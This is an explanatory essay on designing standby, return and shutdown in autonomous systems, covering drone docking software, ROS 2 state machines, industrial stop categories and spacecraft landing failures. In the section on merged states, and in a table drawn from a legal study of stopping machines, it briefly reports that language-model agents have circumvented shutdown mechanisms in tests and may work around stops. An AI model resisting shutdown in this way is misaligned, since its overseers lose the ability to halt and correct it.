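# Mission and operating state in autonomous systems: designing standby, return and shutdown

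## Mission status and operating mode: the basic distinction

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include spacecraft, drones, driverless cars and software agents. Such a system has a *mission status*, which is the state of its task (pending, running, succeeded, failed or cancelled), and an *operating mode*, which is what the system itself is doing (active, on standby, returning, stopped or off). The two tend to change at about the same time, so it is easy to write software that treats them as one, but this causes trouble when a task ends early or something more urgent comes up.

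Consider a drone kept in a docking station at an electrical substation. Every morning it flies a preset route, photographs the equipment, and returns to the dock to recharge. When it takes the last photograph on its list, the inspection is finished, but the drone is still hovering forty metres above a transformer, several hundred metres from the dock, with its battery about half full. Knowing that the inspection is finished is not enough to decide whether anyone may switch off the motors.

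| Mission status | Operating mode | Situation | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending | Standby | In the dock, flight due at nine | Check battery and weather, then launch |
| Running | Active, low on energy | Halfway along the route, battery close to what the trip home needs | Return now, whatever the inspection still lacks, and save the point where the route broke off |
| Succeeded | Returning | Photographs complete, drone still in the air | Keep flight control and obstacle sensing running until touchdown; accept no new route yet |
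| Failed | Standby | In the dock and charging, photographs missing | Nothing urgent for the aircraft; a person or a scheduler decides whether to fly again |
| Cancelled | Standby, in the air | The operator has called off the inspection and then the flight home, so the drone hovers | Send a new command before the battery runs down |

A drone may be charging in its dock without having done the inspection, or it may have taken a complete set of photographs and still be unsafe.

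Commercial systems keep separate records for this reason. *Wayline Management*, DJI's developer reference for its docking-station drones, gives each task a status field with nine values, including in progress, paused, failed, cancelled and partially completed. A separate field for the aircraft has eighteen values, including standby, wayline flight (following a preset route), automatic return and forced landing. The drone sends this value every two seconds. Another field records the reason for the current state, such as low battery, a lost radio signal or high wind.

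Mission status and operating mode are recorded separately, but they constrain each other. DJI's software rejects a command to start a route while the aircraft is landing or returning. If low battery or strong wind forces the drone home mid-route, the task report can store the reason and a breakpoint, which consists of the drone's position, its height and the fraction of the current segment it has covered. An operator can then order it to resume later, so an interruption need not count as a failure. The designer also has to decide where the mission ends. DJI counts landing at the dock and closing the cover as steps of the task, although both come after the last waypoint. One DJI error message reports that the task failed because the dock lost its network connection and that the aircraft automatically returned home, as it was designed to do.

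### Terms

A *state machine* models behaviour as a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Exactly one state holds at any time. A *mode* is a state of the whole system that determines which functions run and which commands the system accepts. A *transition* is a move from one state to another, and a *trigger* is the measured condition or command that starts it. When the drone's battery falls below a threshold, the low reading is the trigger and the change from active to returning is the transition. In this case, returning is a *fallback mode*, which is any mode that a system enters when it leaves its mission early.

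A *fault* is something wrong inside the system, such as a dead motor or a jammed camera. A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, such as an aircraft losing height over a road. Either can occur alone. A jammed camera on the substation drone is a fault that endangers nobody. A rescue helicopter entering the drone's airspace creates a hazard even if the drone has no fault.

A *safe state* is a condition in which the remaining risk is acceptable for as long as the system stays in it. A drone hovering well clear of obstacles is not in a safe state, because its battery can sustain the hover for only minutes. The hover is a pause on the way to a safe state. Whether "off" is safe depends on where the drone is, since shutting down in the dock is safe but shutting down at forty metres causes a crash.

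A *fail-safe* system responds to a fault by giving up the affected function and going to a safe state. The dock's charger can be fail-safe, cutting the current if it overheats, because the only loss is a late inspection. A *fail-operational* system keeps performing a needed function after a fault because stopping would be dangerous. Flight control has to be fail-operational until touchdown, at least for the faults the designer expects. One drone can therefore contain both kinds of function. Even a plain stop requires a design choice, and designers of industrial machinery classify stops by when the power goes off.

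### Two state machines in ROS 2

The same separation appears in ROS 2, the current generation of the Robot Operating System, an open-source framework on which many research and commercial robots run. A robot's software in ROS 2 consists of many programs, called nodes, and one node can request a lengthy job from another by sending it an *action goal*. ROS 2's *Actions* gives the example of a high-level state machine that sends the navigation subsystem a goal to travel to a waypoint, receives progress reports along the way and may cancel the trip.

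In Biggs, Perron and Loretz's (2019) design article for these actions, the receiving node, called the action server, keeps a separate state machine for each goal it accepts. ROS's *GoalStatus* defines a goal as *accepted* while it awaits execution and *executing* once execution begins. The goal ends as *succeeded* if the server achieved it, *canceled* if it ended after an outside request, or *aborted* if the server stopped it without such a request. The difference between canceled and aborted matters to an operator who finds a job unfinished, because an aborted goal suggests a problem with the robot or the site, while a canceled one may only reflect a change of plan.

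There is also a *canceling* state, which begins when the server accepts the request to cancel. Canceling a mission takes time, and the machine has to do something sensible in the meantime. Biggs and colleagues allow the server to carry out shutdown work before it reports the result. On the inspection drone, that might mean closing an image file and folding the camera away.

A node's own condition belongs to a different state machine. Biggs and Foote (2015), in *Managed nodes*, define four steady states:

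- *Unconfigured*: the node exists but holds no settings or stored data.
- *Inactive*: the node has its configuration but does no processing. It reads no incoming data, and requests to it fail at once.
- *Active*: the node does its work.
- *Finalized*: the node has ended, and remains visible only so that developers can examine it before the system removes it.

A node leaves any of these states only when an outside supervisor commands it to, except that an error in an active node starts a transition automatically. The node then tries to clean up, and goes back to unconfigured if it succeeds or to finalized if it fails. Biggs and Foote discourage nodes that manage their own life cycle because this interferes with the supervisor.

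Completing a goal is not one of those transitions. A node that has completed a goal stays active, ready for the next one, until the supervisor changes its state. Nav2, a navigation package for ROS 2, uses both state machines. Requests to travel somewhere are action goals. According to the package catalogue ROS Index, a separate lifecycle manager starts, pauses, resumes, resets and shuts down the nodes.

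ROS did not always separate mission status from operating mode. An early proposal, ROS's *robot actions*, used a single variable with five values: active, undefined, success, preempted and aborted. The last four all meant that the action was inactive, and differed only in what they recorded about the previous goal. The variable therefore could not show that a goal had succeeded while the component was still working. The proposal placed faster low-level controllers beneath the actions, and on a drone these could have kept the aircraft in the air after the action became inactive. But a supervisor that read only this variable would have had no information about those controllers.

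The four node states are too coarse to serve as a vehicle's operating modes. A drone needs an active flight controller whether it is taking photographs, flying home or on standby in mid-air, because making that node inactive would bring the aircraft down. Biggs and Foote expected that more detail would be needed and allowed for further state machines inside any of the four states. Micro-ROS, a version of ROS for small embedded computers, adds modes within the active state. ROS-RVFT's *I1. Provide an API for querying and updating internal lifecycle* notes that developers can use these modes for sleep and power saving.

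Drone software outside ROS follows a similar pattern. MAVLink is a message protocol that links many drones to their ground stations, and Docs.rs' *Enum mavlink::ualberta::MissionState* lists its mission states, among them not started, active, paused and complete. These don't depend on whether the vehicle is in a mode that can execute the mission. The vehicle has separate states, which include standby, active, critical (abnormal, but still able to navigate), emergency and power-off in the copy of the protocol's definitions hosted by ROS.

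Two state machines need to be coordinated. In Robotics StackExchange's *[ROS2] How to abort an action goal before the server is shutdown?*, a developer described shutting down an action server in the middle of a goal. Under ROS 1, the server had aborted the goal and told the client. Under ROS 2, the client kept waiting, and the developer's attempt to report a result during shutdown produced an error that the goal did not exist. This is one user's experience and may partly reflect how that user wrote the program. Still, the practical lesson is that whatever takes a component out of service should also close the record of the job it was doing.

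### Mission manager and contingency manager

Drone software often divides decision-making in the same way. *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026) describes a *mission manager* that executes the plan the operator has uploaded. (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system, the drone together with its supporting equipment.) The plan is a series of waypoints, each with a position, a time or speed, a flight behaviour such as "loiter" or "land", and perhaps a task such as taking a picture. A *contingency manager*, which may be part of the mission manager or separate, responds to problems such as engine failure, a lost link or a collision threat by triggering an alternate plan or a terminal one, such as an emergency landing. It has to minimise the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft while trying to preserve the drone,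 but it does not aim to complete the mission.

The contingency manager's options depend on the site. In one of the paper's cases, a drone carries spare parts to an offshore wind farm. If the turbine is not ready to receive it, the drone flies waiting laps, so the mission is still running although nothing is being delivered. If something goes wrong, the drone returns home or, as a last resort, deliberately crashes into the sea to protect people and equipment. A drone that brings relief goods to a disaster area has no such last resort, because nobody knows of a safe place to crash and the aid workers may need the aircraft for the next load.

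Nagarajan and colleagues criticise today's contingency procedures as "purely tactical in nature" because they respond to the immediate situation without weighing the mission's goals. A drone that finds one drop site blocked might do better to visit its other sites than to fly home. They call this a strategic response, meaning one that drops goals, reorders them or abandons the mission. They argue for onboard software that weighs mission success against the aircraft's survival. For instance, if two plans achieve every goal, the software should prefer the one with more landing sites within reach.

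This tends to support keeping mission status and operating mode separate, because software can only trade one off against the other if it has a separate value for each. The paper also keeps the response to a lost link or a lost engine immediate, without waiting for deliberation about goals. How well the combined planner would work is still unknown, because two of the three scenarios are fictitious, the literature survey is not systematic, and the integrated architecture has not yet been built and flown.

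### What goes wrong when they merge

Suppose the substation drone had a single variable, "done", and its software shut the drone down whenever "done" became true. The drone would then stop flying as soon as it took the last photograph. Programmers would quickly notice that error. A subtler one is more likely, in which the software switches off obstacle sensing or link monitoring when it closes the mission, although the drone still needs both to fly home. The problem is worse if the task only appears finished, for example because a counter has registered photographs that the camera never stored. The remedy is to make the transition to "stopped" or "off" depend on whether the drone is on the ground, in the dock, with its motors idle, regardless of whether the inspection succeeded.

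The opposite error is to keep running because the task appears unfinished. If success is the only way out of the active mode, a drone with ten photographs left to take will keep flying after its battery is too low to bring it home. It will also circle indefinitely around a transformer hidden behind a parked crane. In such a design, a stop command is an obstacle to finishing the task, and in some tests language-model agents have circumvented the shutdown mechanism, apparently for this reason. The designer therefore needs to provide exits from the active mode that work regardless of mission status, and these must include low energy and an operator's command.

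Which of the two errors is worse depends on the machine. A warehouse robot that stops too soon has to repeat a trip, but an aircraft that stops too soon may crash and hit someone.

The designer begins with the hazards and chooses a safe state for each, because every fallback mode must end in one. The next step is to decide how the system detects that its mission has succeeded, failed or been cancelled. The designer can then build the fallback modes, which are standby, return to base and stopping in place. Next, the designer works out how to switch between controllers, because a handover can make a vehicle unstable or carry it beyond the point from which it can still reach safety. The fallback modes then need testing before anyone relies on them. If the system learns its behaviour from an objective, the designer must also find an objective under which the system allows itself to be shut down.

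## Choosing a safe state for each hazard

To choose a safe state for each hazard, a designer asks what would happen if the system lost power, held still, went home or carried on, and how long it would have to stay in that condition. The risk has to stay acceptable for that long, often until a person can reach the machine.

Suppose a rescue helicopter approaches the substation while the inspection drone is in the air. If the drone loses power, it falls forty metres onto live equipment. If it holds still, it may be in the helicopter's way. Flying home takes it several hundred metres through the same airspace, and continuing the inspection keeps it there even longer. The best option is probably to descend at once and land on a patch of ground the designer has marked as clear. If the battery is running down instead, the drone should go home if it has the energy and land on the clear patch if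 it doesn't. Landing on the patch would deal with either hazard, so a designer may prefer to use it for both, since every extra fallback mode is one more to build and test.

The designer also needs to know what the safe state depends on. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, describes a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil that was parked for the night in July 2013 on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When a fire broke out in the lead locomotive, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away and the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town, where the fire and explosions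 killed 47 people. Shutting off the engine was a reasonable response to the fire, but the parked train depended on that engine to stay still.

Satellites can lose their fallback in a similar way. Hogan (2009), in *Effective Fault Management Guidelines*, a handbook for uncrewed spacecraft in near-Earth orbit, warns that a spare unit is no help if the event that disables the original also disables the spare. A solar flare that blinds the optical sensors a satellite uses to work out where it is pointing will also blind the spares. The satellite then needs a different kind of sensor or a degraded mode in which it can wait. Hogan also wants designers to decide early which faults the satellite must handle alone and which it can leave to operators on the ground. This decision affects how long the safe state must last.

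The table applies the four questions to a typical machine of each kind in the middle of its work.

| System | Loses power | Holds still | Goes home | Carries on | Usual safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Motors stop driving, but the arm may sag or drop its load | Safe while motors or brakes hold the load | On the way to its rest position it could hit someone | Dangerous if a person is within reach | Stationary, brakes on, load secure |
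| Drone in flight | Falls | Safe for minutes, until the battery runs low | Safe with enough energy and a clear route | Uses energy it needs for landing | On the ground, motors off |
| Spacecraft | Loses heating, pointing and radio contact, perhaps for good | Stays in orbit, but must keep its solar panels facing the Sun | Rarely possible | May drain the battery or damage an instrument | Powered, panels facing the Sun, listening for commands |
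| Car on a motorway | Slows in traffic, and may lose its lights and steering assistance | Other vehicles may hit it if it stops in its lane | Usually too far | Acceptable briefly, if it can still sense the road and steer | Parked away from traffic |
| Chemical plant | Cooling and stirring may end while the reaction continues | Heat and pressure may build up | Nowhere to go | Acceptable only while temperature and pressure stay within limits | Cool, at low pressure, with reactive material isolated |

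Switching a system off is safe if power only drives a dangerous motion. If power also holds something up, cools it or keeps it in radio contact, cutting the power creates a new hazard. Spacecraft engineers therefore use a powered waiting state, called safe mode, and designers of automated cars aim for a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that takes the surrounding traffic into account.

### Three ways to stop a machine

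Designers of industrial machinery have standard terms for these choices. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists them for the company's own robot arms:

- *Category 0*: the machine loses power immediately. This is an uncontrolled stop.
- *Category 1*: the machine comes to rest under control and then loses power.
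- *Category 2*: the machine comes to rest under control and keeps its power.

The choice of stop depends on the risk assessment and on what the machine has to do, as Schneider Electric explains. The stops are not numbered in order of safety.

An arm may be lifting a 20-kilogram casting over a workbench when someone steps within reach. A category 0 stop immediately cuts the motors' torque. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, written for its motor drives, describes the drive as coasting to a stop provided that no external force acts against this. Gravity is such a force, so a raised arm can sink until its brakes grip. If the brakes take 0.1 seconds to grip and nothing else slows the fall, the load drops ½ × 9.81 × 0.1² metres, or about 5 centimetres. If they take 0.3 seconds, it drops about 44 centimetres. Gearing and friction normally reduce these distances.

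The gripper needs separate attention because some types drop the casting when they lose power. An electromagnet releases it immediately, and a suction gripper may release it as the vacuum leaks away, but a gripper held shut by springs keeps its hold. According to ManualsLib's *Glossaries*, part of a robot manual, a category 0 stop may also take the arm off its programmed path because each joint brakes as fast as it can.

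In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm along its path and support the casting until the arm is still. The brakes then hold the arm and the power goes off. ABB's IRC5 robot controller cuts the power after about one second, according to ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*. The arm can still hit someone while it is slowing, so the designer has to place fences and sensors far enough away to allow for the stopping distance. If the arm were moving at 1.5 metres per second and slowed evenly over one second, it would travel another 75 centimetres.

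In a category 2 stop, the motors stay powered and keep holding the casting, so work can resume quickly. But with the power on, a fault in the drive or its software could move the arm. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, rules out category 2 for shutdown when there is danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode.

For this arm, the natural choice is a category 1 stop with a gripper that keeps its grip without power. But this controlled stop needs a working controller. The robot manual permits a category 0 stop when a fault occurs in the safety-related part of the control system, where a controlled stop can't be relied on. The designer should therefore provide both types of stop and make sure that the brakes and gripper can cope with an abrupt category 0 stop.

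### What the 2025 robot standard requires

The problem of the dropped load also appears in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and applies to manufacturers, while Part 2 covers the complete application and applies to integrators, the firms that install robots in working cells (RoboticsTomorrow, *Updated ISO 10218*, 2025). Part 1 treats the robot as "an incomplete machine" (ISO, *Robotics*, 2025). This division makes sense for stopping because a manufacturer may not know what the arm will hold or who will stand beside it.

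The new edition adds a *normal stop*, separate from the emergency stop. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, says this stop should be safe, for example by not releasing the load unintentionally. It should also discourage workers from using the emergency stop for ordinary halts. Using a category 0 emergency stop every day would repeatedly expose the machine and its load to an abrupt loss of power.

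Other changes make the requirements more explicit. The new edition requires more than twenty safety functions, up from just a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. IDEC, a supplier of industrial controls, reports that the list of significant hazards has grown from three pages to eight, and that there are new clauses on local and remote control and on a single point of control. At restart, a single point of control prevents one person from moving the robot remotely while another is working on it. The standard now also covers cybersecurity where it affects robot safety, according to ANSI, the American standards body.

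ISO 10218-1 does not apply to airborne, space, medical or consumer robots. The designer of an inspection drone can use the standard's method but must find binding requirements elsewhere.

### Why a plant shuts down in sequence

In a reactor where two liquids combine and give off heat, cooling water carries the heat away and a stirrer spreads it evenly. If an operator cuts all power, the cooling pump and stirrer stop, but the chemicals already in the vessel keep reacting. The temperature rises, which speeds up the reaction and releases heat faster. Heat production grows roughly exponentially with temperature, while heat loss through the vessel wall grows only in proportion to the temperature difference between the vessel and its surroundings. Past a certain point, the vessel cannot lose heat as fast as the reaction produces it, and the pressure may burst the vessel.

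The operator has to close the feed first and keep the cooling and stirring going until the reaction dies down. The operator can safely lower the pressure, clear out the remaining reactive material and switch off the pumps only after that. The order varies with the process, so engineers have to work it out in advance. Even when a US federal court halts a dangerous workplace, Perez notes, its order must let the necessary people stay to end operations "in a safe and orderly manner".

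Because power can fail at any time, engineers also try to design systems so that losing power triggers the right actions. For instance, one spring can close the feed valve while another opens a valve from a raised tank of cooling water. This arrangement is common in industry, although Perez notes that the relevant standard, IEC 61511, does not require it.

Plants also have several layers of protection. Operators respond to alarms, and if they do not bring the process under control, a separate system of sensors, logic and valves shuts it down. Relief valves and physical containment are the next layers. These layers can fail too. At DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas in 2014, alarms sounded, but the operators mistook the high pressure for a familiar problem with condensate. The release of methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, killed four workers. In 2017, investigators found malware that could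 reprogram the automatic shutdown controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

### Reset and restart

Once a machine has stopped, something has to keep it stopped. An emergency-stop button *latches*, which means that the stop stays in force until someone deliberately resets it. Resetting must not itself restart the machine. A safe restart has four steps:

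1. The machine stops and rejects every start command.
2. A person deals with the cause and checks that nobody is in danger.
3. A person resets the stop. The machine can now accept a start command but remains still.
4. A person gives a new start command.

Keeping steps 3 and 4 separate protects anyone the person at the button cannot see, such as a maintenance worker clearing a jam behind the machine. It also protects against a start signal that was on when the emergency began and has stayed on. The controller should ignore that signal and wait for a new one.

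A returning power supply creates the same danger. According to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*, the US industrial machinery standard NFPA 79 requires non-retentive relays for a category 0 stop, which are electrical switches that do not keep their previous position when the power fails. The standard also requires a reset to the initial state.

The mission record can cause an unwanted restart after an emergency stop. If the task still has the status "running", the mission software may send its next movement command as soon as a reset makes the robot ready. An emergency stop should therefore suspend or cancel the task. The robot should resume it only on a fresh instruction, because it usually can't establish why somebody pressed the stop or whether that reason has gone. Some other pauses don't need a fresh instruction. For example, a drone that waited for strong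 wind to pass can reasonably continue by itself, because it can measure whether the wind has dropped.

More people should have the authority to stop a machine than to restart it. An unnecessary stop usually wastes time, but a mistaken restart may injure the person the stop was meant to protect. Whoever authorises a restart needs to know that the cause of the stop is gone and that nobody is exposed to the hazard. In a robot cell, that person may be a trained operator who has checked the whole cell. In a chemical plant, it should be a qualified operator who understands the condition of the process.

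When a fault could affect a whole fleet, the decision may belong to a regulator. Perez describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of the second of two fatal crashes and before any finding of cause. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. The FAA lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the corrective actions each aircraft needed before flying again. Restarting required much stronger evidence than stopping. A good reason to give this decision to an outside body is that the manufacturer and the airlines lose money while the aircraft are grounded.

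Designers can also divide authority between people and software. Hogan notes that a satellite's onboard protection can block harmful commands from the ground, and recommends that its designers agree early with flight operators on the limits of this authority. Otherwise, the software might reject a command that operators need for recovery.

### What the law requires

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act, the person who oversees a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that allows the system to "come to a halt in a safe state" (European Commission, *Article 14*). The high-risk class includes some uses in recruitment and critical infrastructure.

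The EU AI Act does not define a safe state. The provider must build in a way to interrupt the system, and Article 26(5) requires the organisation using the system to suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. But Perez finds no rule on who may authorise a restart or what evidence that person needs. No public authority has the power to operate the built-in stop.

Perez argues that a legal duty to provide a "stop button" hides large differences between technologies, and distinguishes four kinds of stop.

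| Kind of stop | Example | Who may stop it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Escalator | Anyone present | People may fail to press the button, or press it without cause |
| Sequenced | Process plant | Qualified operators; regulators and courts can also intervene | An abrupt stop can cause an accident |
| Networked | Railway | Passengers can raise an alarm; drivers and controllers act on it | One stopped train can endanger others |
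| Distributed | AI agent that uses several firms' services | Each firm can stop its own part | Other parts may keep running, and the agent may work around the stop |

Even an escalator is harder to make safe than it looks. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later. A stationary machine may also be a hazard to others, as a stalled train is to the train behind it. In 1898, London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first, and lay small explosive charges on the rails to warn the next driver.

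For an AI agent, Perez identifies six places to intervene: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them and the power supply. None is sufficient alone. If the provider stops the model, instructions the model has already issued may still take effect. If someone cuts off one tool, the program may try another. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs needed to find out what happened, and it does not recall messages already sent. A safe state for such an agent therefore has to cover its unfinished actions as well as the program itself. Perez suggests delaying certain irreversible actions so that a person can stop a bank transfer before it settles or recover a deleted file.

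Existing law contains little of this detail. Perez examined forty AI-governance instruments, including statutes, technical standards and company policies, and found binding stop requirements in seven. These are the EU AI Act, a California law, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and a Vietnamese law. Only the EU Act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. The others mostly concern a service or its use. California's law, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has removed the system's ability to label AI-generated content. None of the forty specifies the order of steps in a shutdown, though the survey is probably not exhaustive.

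Perez also studied how often harmful AI systems were stopped, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms. Two language-model systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents. Perez then removed those in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213. In 972 of these, or about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system. The rest came from companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers.

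In 632 of the cases without a stop, Perez judged that a stop had been possible but that either the technology or the legal authority for it was missing. Legal authority was missing in 506 of these. But for physical harm, technology was missing in 51 of 64 cases, and for agentic systems, which include software agents as well as self-driving cars and robots, it was missing in 30 of 35. This suggests that the designers of such machines cannot leave the problem to lawmakers, although the numbers are small and 18 of the 51 physical-harm cases involved chatbots.

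The 80 per cent figure describes reported incidents and is not a failure rate for AI systems, because a stop that quietly prevents harm is less likely to reach the database. The figure also depends on Perez's definition, which does not count withdrawing a system after the harm was complete as a stop. In one case, a security robot collided with a child in a shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but the incident counts as having no stop.

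Using language models as coders adds further uncertainty. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of incidents, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60 per cent. Perez checked 24 cases on which the models agreed and changed the result in five, which shows that two models can make the same mistake. He had deliberately chosen difficult cases, so this does not give an error rate for the whole set.

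The finding about legal authority is the least secure. Perez instructed the models to treat harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, and both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is the lack of reliable screening technology would classify many of these cases differently. The figure for incidents without a stop is more secure. It was 82.6 per cent among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically.

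## Detecting that the mission is over

A mission can end in four ways: the system detects success, it detects failure, it reaches a limit on time or resources, or an operator cancels the task. Each ending needs different evidence, as in the substation drone example.

| Ending | Evidence needed | On the inspection drone | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | A measurement of the result | The stored photographs open properly and show the right equipment | A counter that records commands to the camera instead of stored pictures |
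| Failure | Proof that the goal is out of reach, or a set number of failed attempts | Three approaches to a transformer, all blocked | An obstacle that would have moved a minute later |
| Limit reached | A clock or meter independent of the mission software | Forty minutes have passed since take-off | A clock that starts again whenever the software restarts |
| Cancelled | A command from an authorised person that identifies this task | The control room cancels this morning's flight | A delayed command meant for yesterday's flight |

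When a time limit expires, the drone may have taken every photograph or none, so the software still has to check the result before it records a mission status. A lost radio link does not count as a cancellation either, because nobody has decided to cancel the mission.

### Ending too early and ending too late

A completion check can end the mission too early or too late, and the costs of these two errors determine how much evidence it should require. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence so far, that the mission is over. Ending now costs *E* if the mission is in fact unfinished, and carrying on costs *L* if it is in fact over. Ending has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)*E* is less than *pL*, which means when

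*p* > *E* / (*E* + *L*).

If a repeat flight costs the drone's owner fifty times as much as another minute in the air, the drone should end its inspection once *p* passes 50/51, or about 98 per cent. If cutting a lander's engines too soon is a thousand times as bad as cutting them a moment late, the threshold is 99.9 per cent.

The designer can't always wait for that much certainty, because *L* tends to grow with time. A lander whose engines keep firing on the ground may tip over, and a drone that stays out to take one more photograph uses energy it needs to get home. Irreversible endings need the most care. *Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events*, a NASA study, counts engine cutoff during landing among the events that must succeed for a mission to reach its goals.

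### Why three readings may be no better than one

A common way to avoid ending a mission too early is to require several readings in a row that indicate it is over. If a touchdown sensor gives a false reading with probability 0.01 and the readings are independent, the probability that three in a row are false is 0.01³, or one in a million.

That figure applies to a single set of three readings. Software that reads the sensor 100 times a second takes 6,000 readings in a minute, which contain 5,998 overlapping sets of three, so the probability of at least one false touchdown in that minute is about 0.6 per cent. Requiring three readings also makes real touchdowns harder to detect. If the sensor registers a real touchdown 95 per cent of the time, three readings in a row will all register it only about 86 per cent of the time, so the engines may run a little longer.

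The bigger problem is that the readings may not be independent. At 100 readings a second, three readings span only 20 milliseconds, so a vibration that lasts 30 milliseconds can corrupt them all. If this happens on one descent in a thousand, the risk of falsely detecting touchdown is at least one in a thousand, however small the calculated risk from random errors. Spacing the readings further apart would protect against such a short vibration but not against a jammed sensor. A second sensor helps if it works on a different principle, because the same disturbance is then unlikely to affect both.

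### Mars Polar Lander: a touchdown signal in mid-air

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It went silent before entering the atmosphere, as planned, and nobody heard from it again. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives the probable cause as premature shutdown of the descent engines. (JPL is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission for NASA.)

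Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that detected contact with the ground and started the engine shutdown, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. Engineers knew these sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, and they required the software to ignore it. But the requirement did not describe the event specifically, and the programmers failed to account for it, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) adds that neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for anyone to verify that such signals were harmless.

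The legs unfolded before the lander separated from its parachute and began its powered descent. The software started using the touchdown data only later, at a height of 40 metres, so a momentary signal from the unfolding legs could matter only if the software had stored it. The stored signal would then have shut the engines down at once, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

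These figures are consistent if the lander was still descending at about 14 metres per second when the engines stopped. Martian gravity is about 3.7 metres per second squared, so a 40-metre fall from rest would end at only 17 metres per second, not 22 metres per second. Even at 14 metres per second, the lander would have needed almost three seconds to reach the ground. It therefore could not have touched down at the moment the software began using the data, and checking the signal against the altitude could have shown that it was false.

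The 40-metre threshold was an *arming condition*, a condition that must hold before the software acts on a signal. It did not require the signal to be recent. Clearing any stored touchdown signal at 40 metres and waiting for a new one fixes this. A machine that has just come out of an emergency stop needs the same protection against a start signal that has stayed on.

The JPL Special Review Board found that the landing radar worked only down to about 40 metres, so it could not have confirmed the touchdown. Requiring the sensors on all three legs to agree might not have helped much either, because unfolding the legs could disturb all of them.

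Before the landing, a team of more than fifty senior experts had identified a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure. The team had no concerns after the contractor, Lockheed Martin, described the software and its tests, but the software did not behave as Lockheed Martin intended.

The lander sent no data during its descent, so the evidence for this account comes from studying its design. The Board had "little doubt" about the probable cause but could not rule out others, such as a loss of control or a landing site too rough to survive. Its main recommendation for the next lander was to transmit data during the descent.

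### Hakuto-R Mission 1: zero altitude at five kilometres

In April 2023 Hakuto-R Mission 1, a lander built by the Japanese company ispace, crashed on the Moon after its software misjudged its altitude. As the lander crossed the rim of the Atlas crater on its way to a site inside, the ground beneath it dropped by about three kilometres, and its laser rangefinder correctly measured the sudden increase in height. Mehta's *Moon Monday #129* explains that the software filtered out abrupt changes in altitude to protect against faulty hardware. SpaceNews reports that the onboard computer disregarded the rangefinder's altitude data at the rim.

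The estimated altitude reached zero when the lander was still about five kilometres above the surface. According to ispace, the lander kept descending slowly past its scheduled landing time until it ran out of fuel, and then probably fell freely.

A filter like this makes sense if large jumps usually come from broken sensors. But a broken sensor often gives erratic readings, while a sensor that keeps disagreeing with the estimate by a similar amount may be right. A designer can let the filter discard a few readings and then have the software recheck its estimate. On Hakuto-R, another sign of trouble was that the estimated altitude was zero but the lander had not touched the ground.

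The lander needed a time limit that triggered a new altitude estimate, including the rangefinder's readings, while it still had enough fuel to use the estimate. Shutting down the engines at the time limit would only have made it crash sooner. Whether a new estimate would have allowed a safe landing depends on how much fuel was left.

The company had moved the landing site in February 2021. It later acknowledged that its simulations had not adequately covered the terrain on the route, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Japanese Lunar Lander Hakuto-R M1 Failed Due to Software Error*. The filter's assumption about sudden jumps therefore suited the new route less well, and the simulations did not show this.

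### Ariane 501: a finished job that kept running

A mission often contains smaller jobs that end before it does. The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996, as flight Ariane 501. Its two inertial reference systems, which measured its motion and orientation, used an alignment function to prepare for launch. The function had no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, because of a requirement for the older Ariane 4 that did not apply to Ariane 5.

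Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 early in the flight, so a value in the alignment function grew much larger than the programmers had expected. The software tried to convert it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. The conversion had no protection against larger values, and the resulting error shut the unit down.

The European Space Agency's summary *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that the rocket behaved normally until 36 seconds into the flight sequence, when both inertial units failed. The main computer then treated an error pattern from one of them as flight data and turned the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that did not exist. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reports that the rocket veered off its path at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, broke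 up and exploded.

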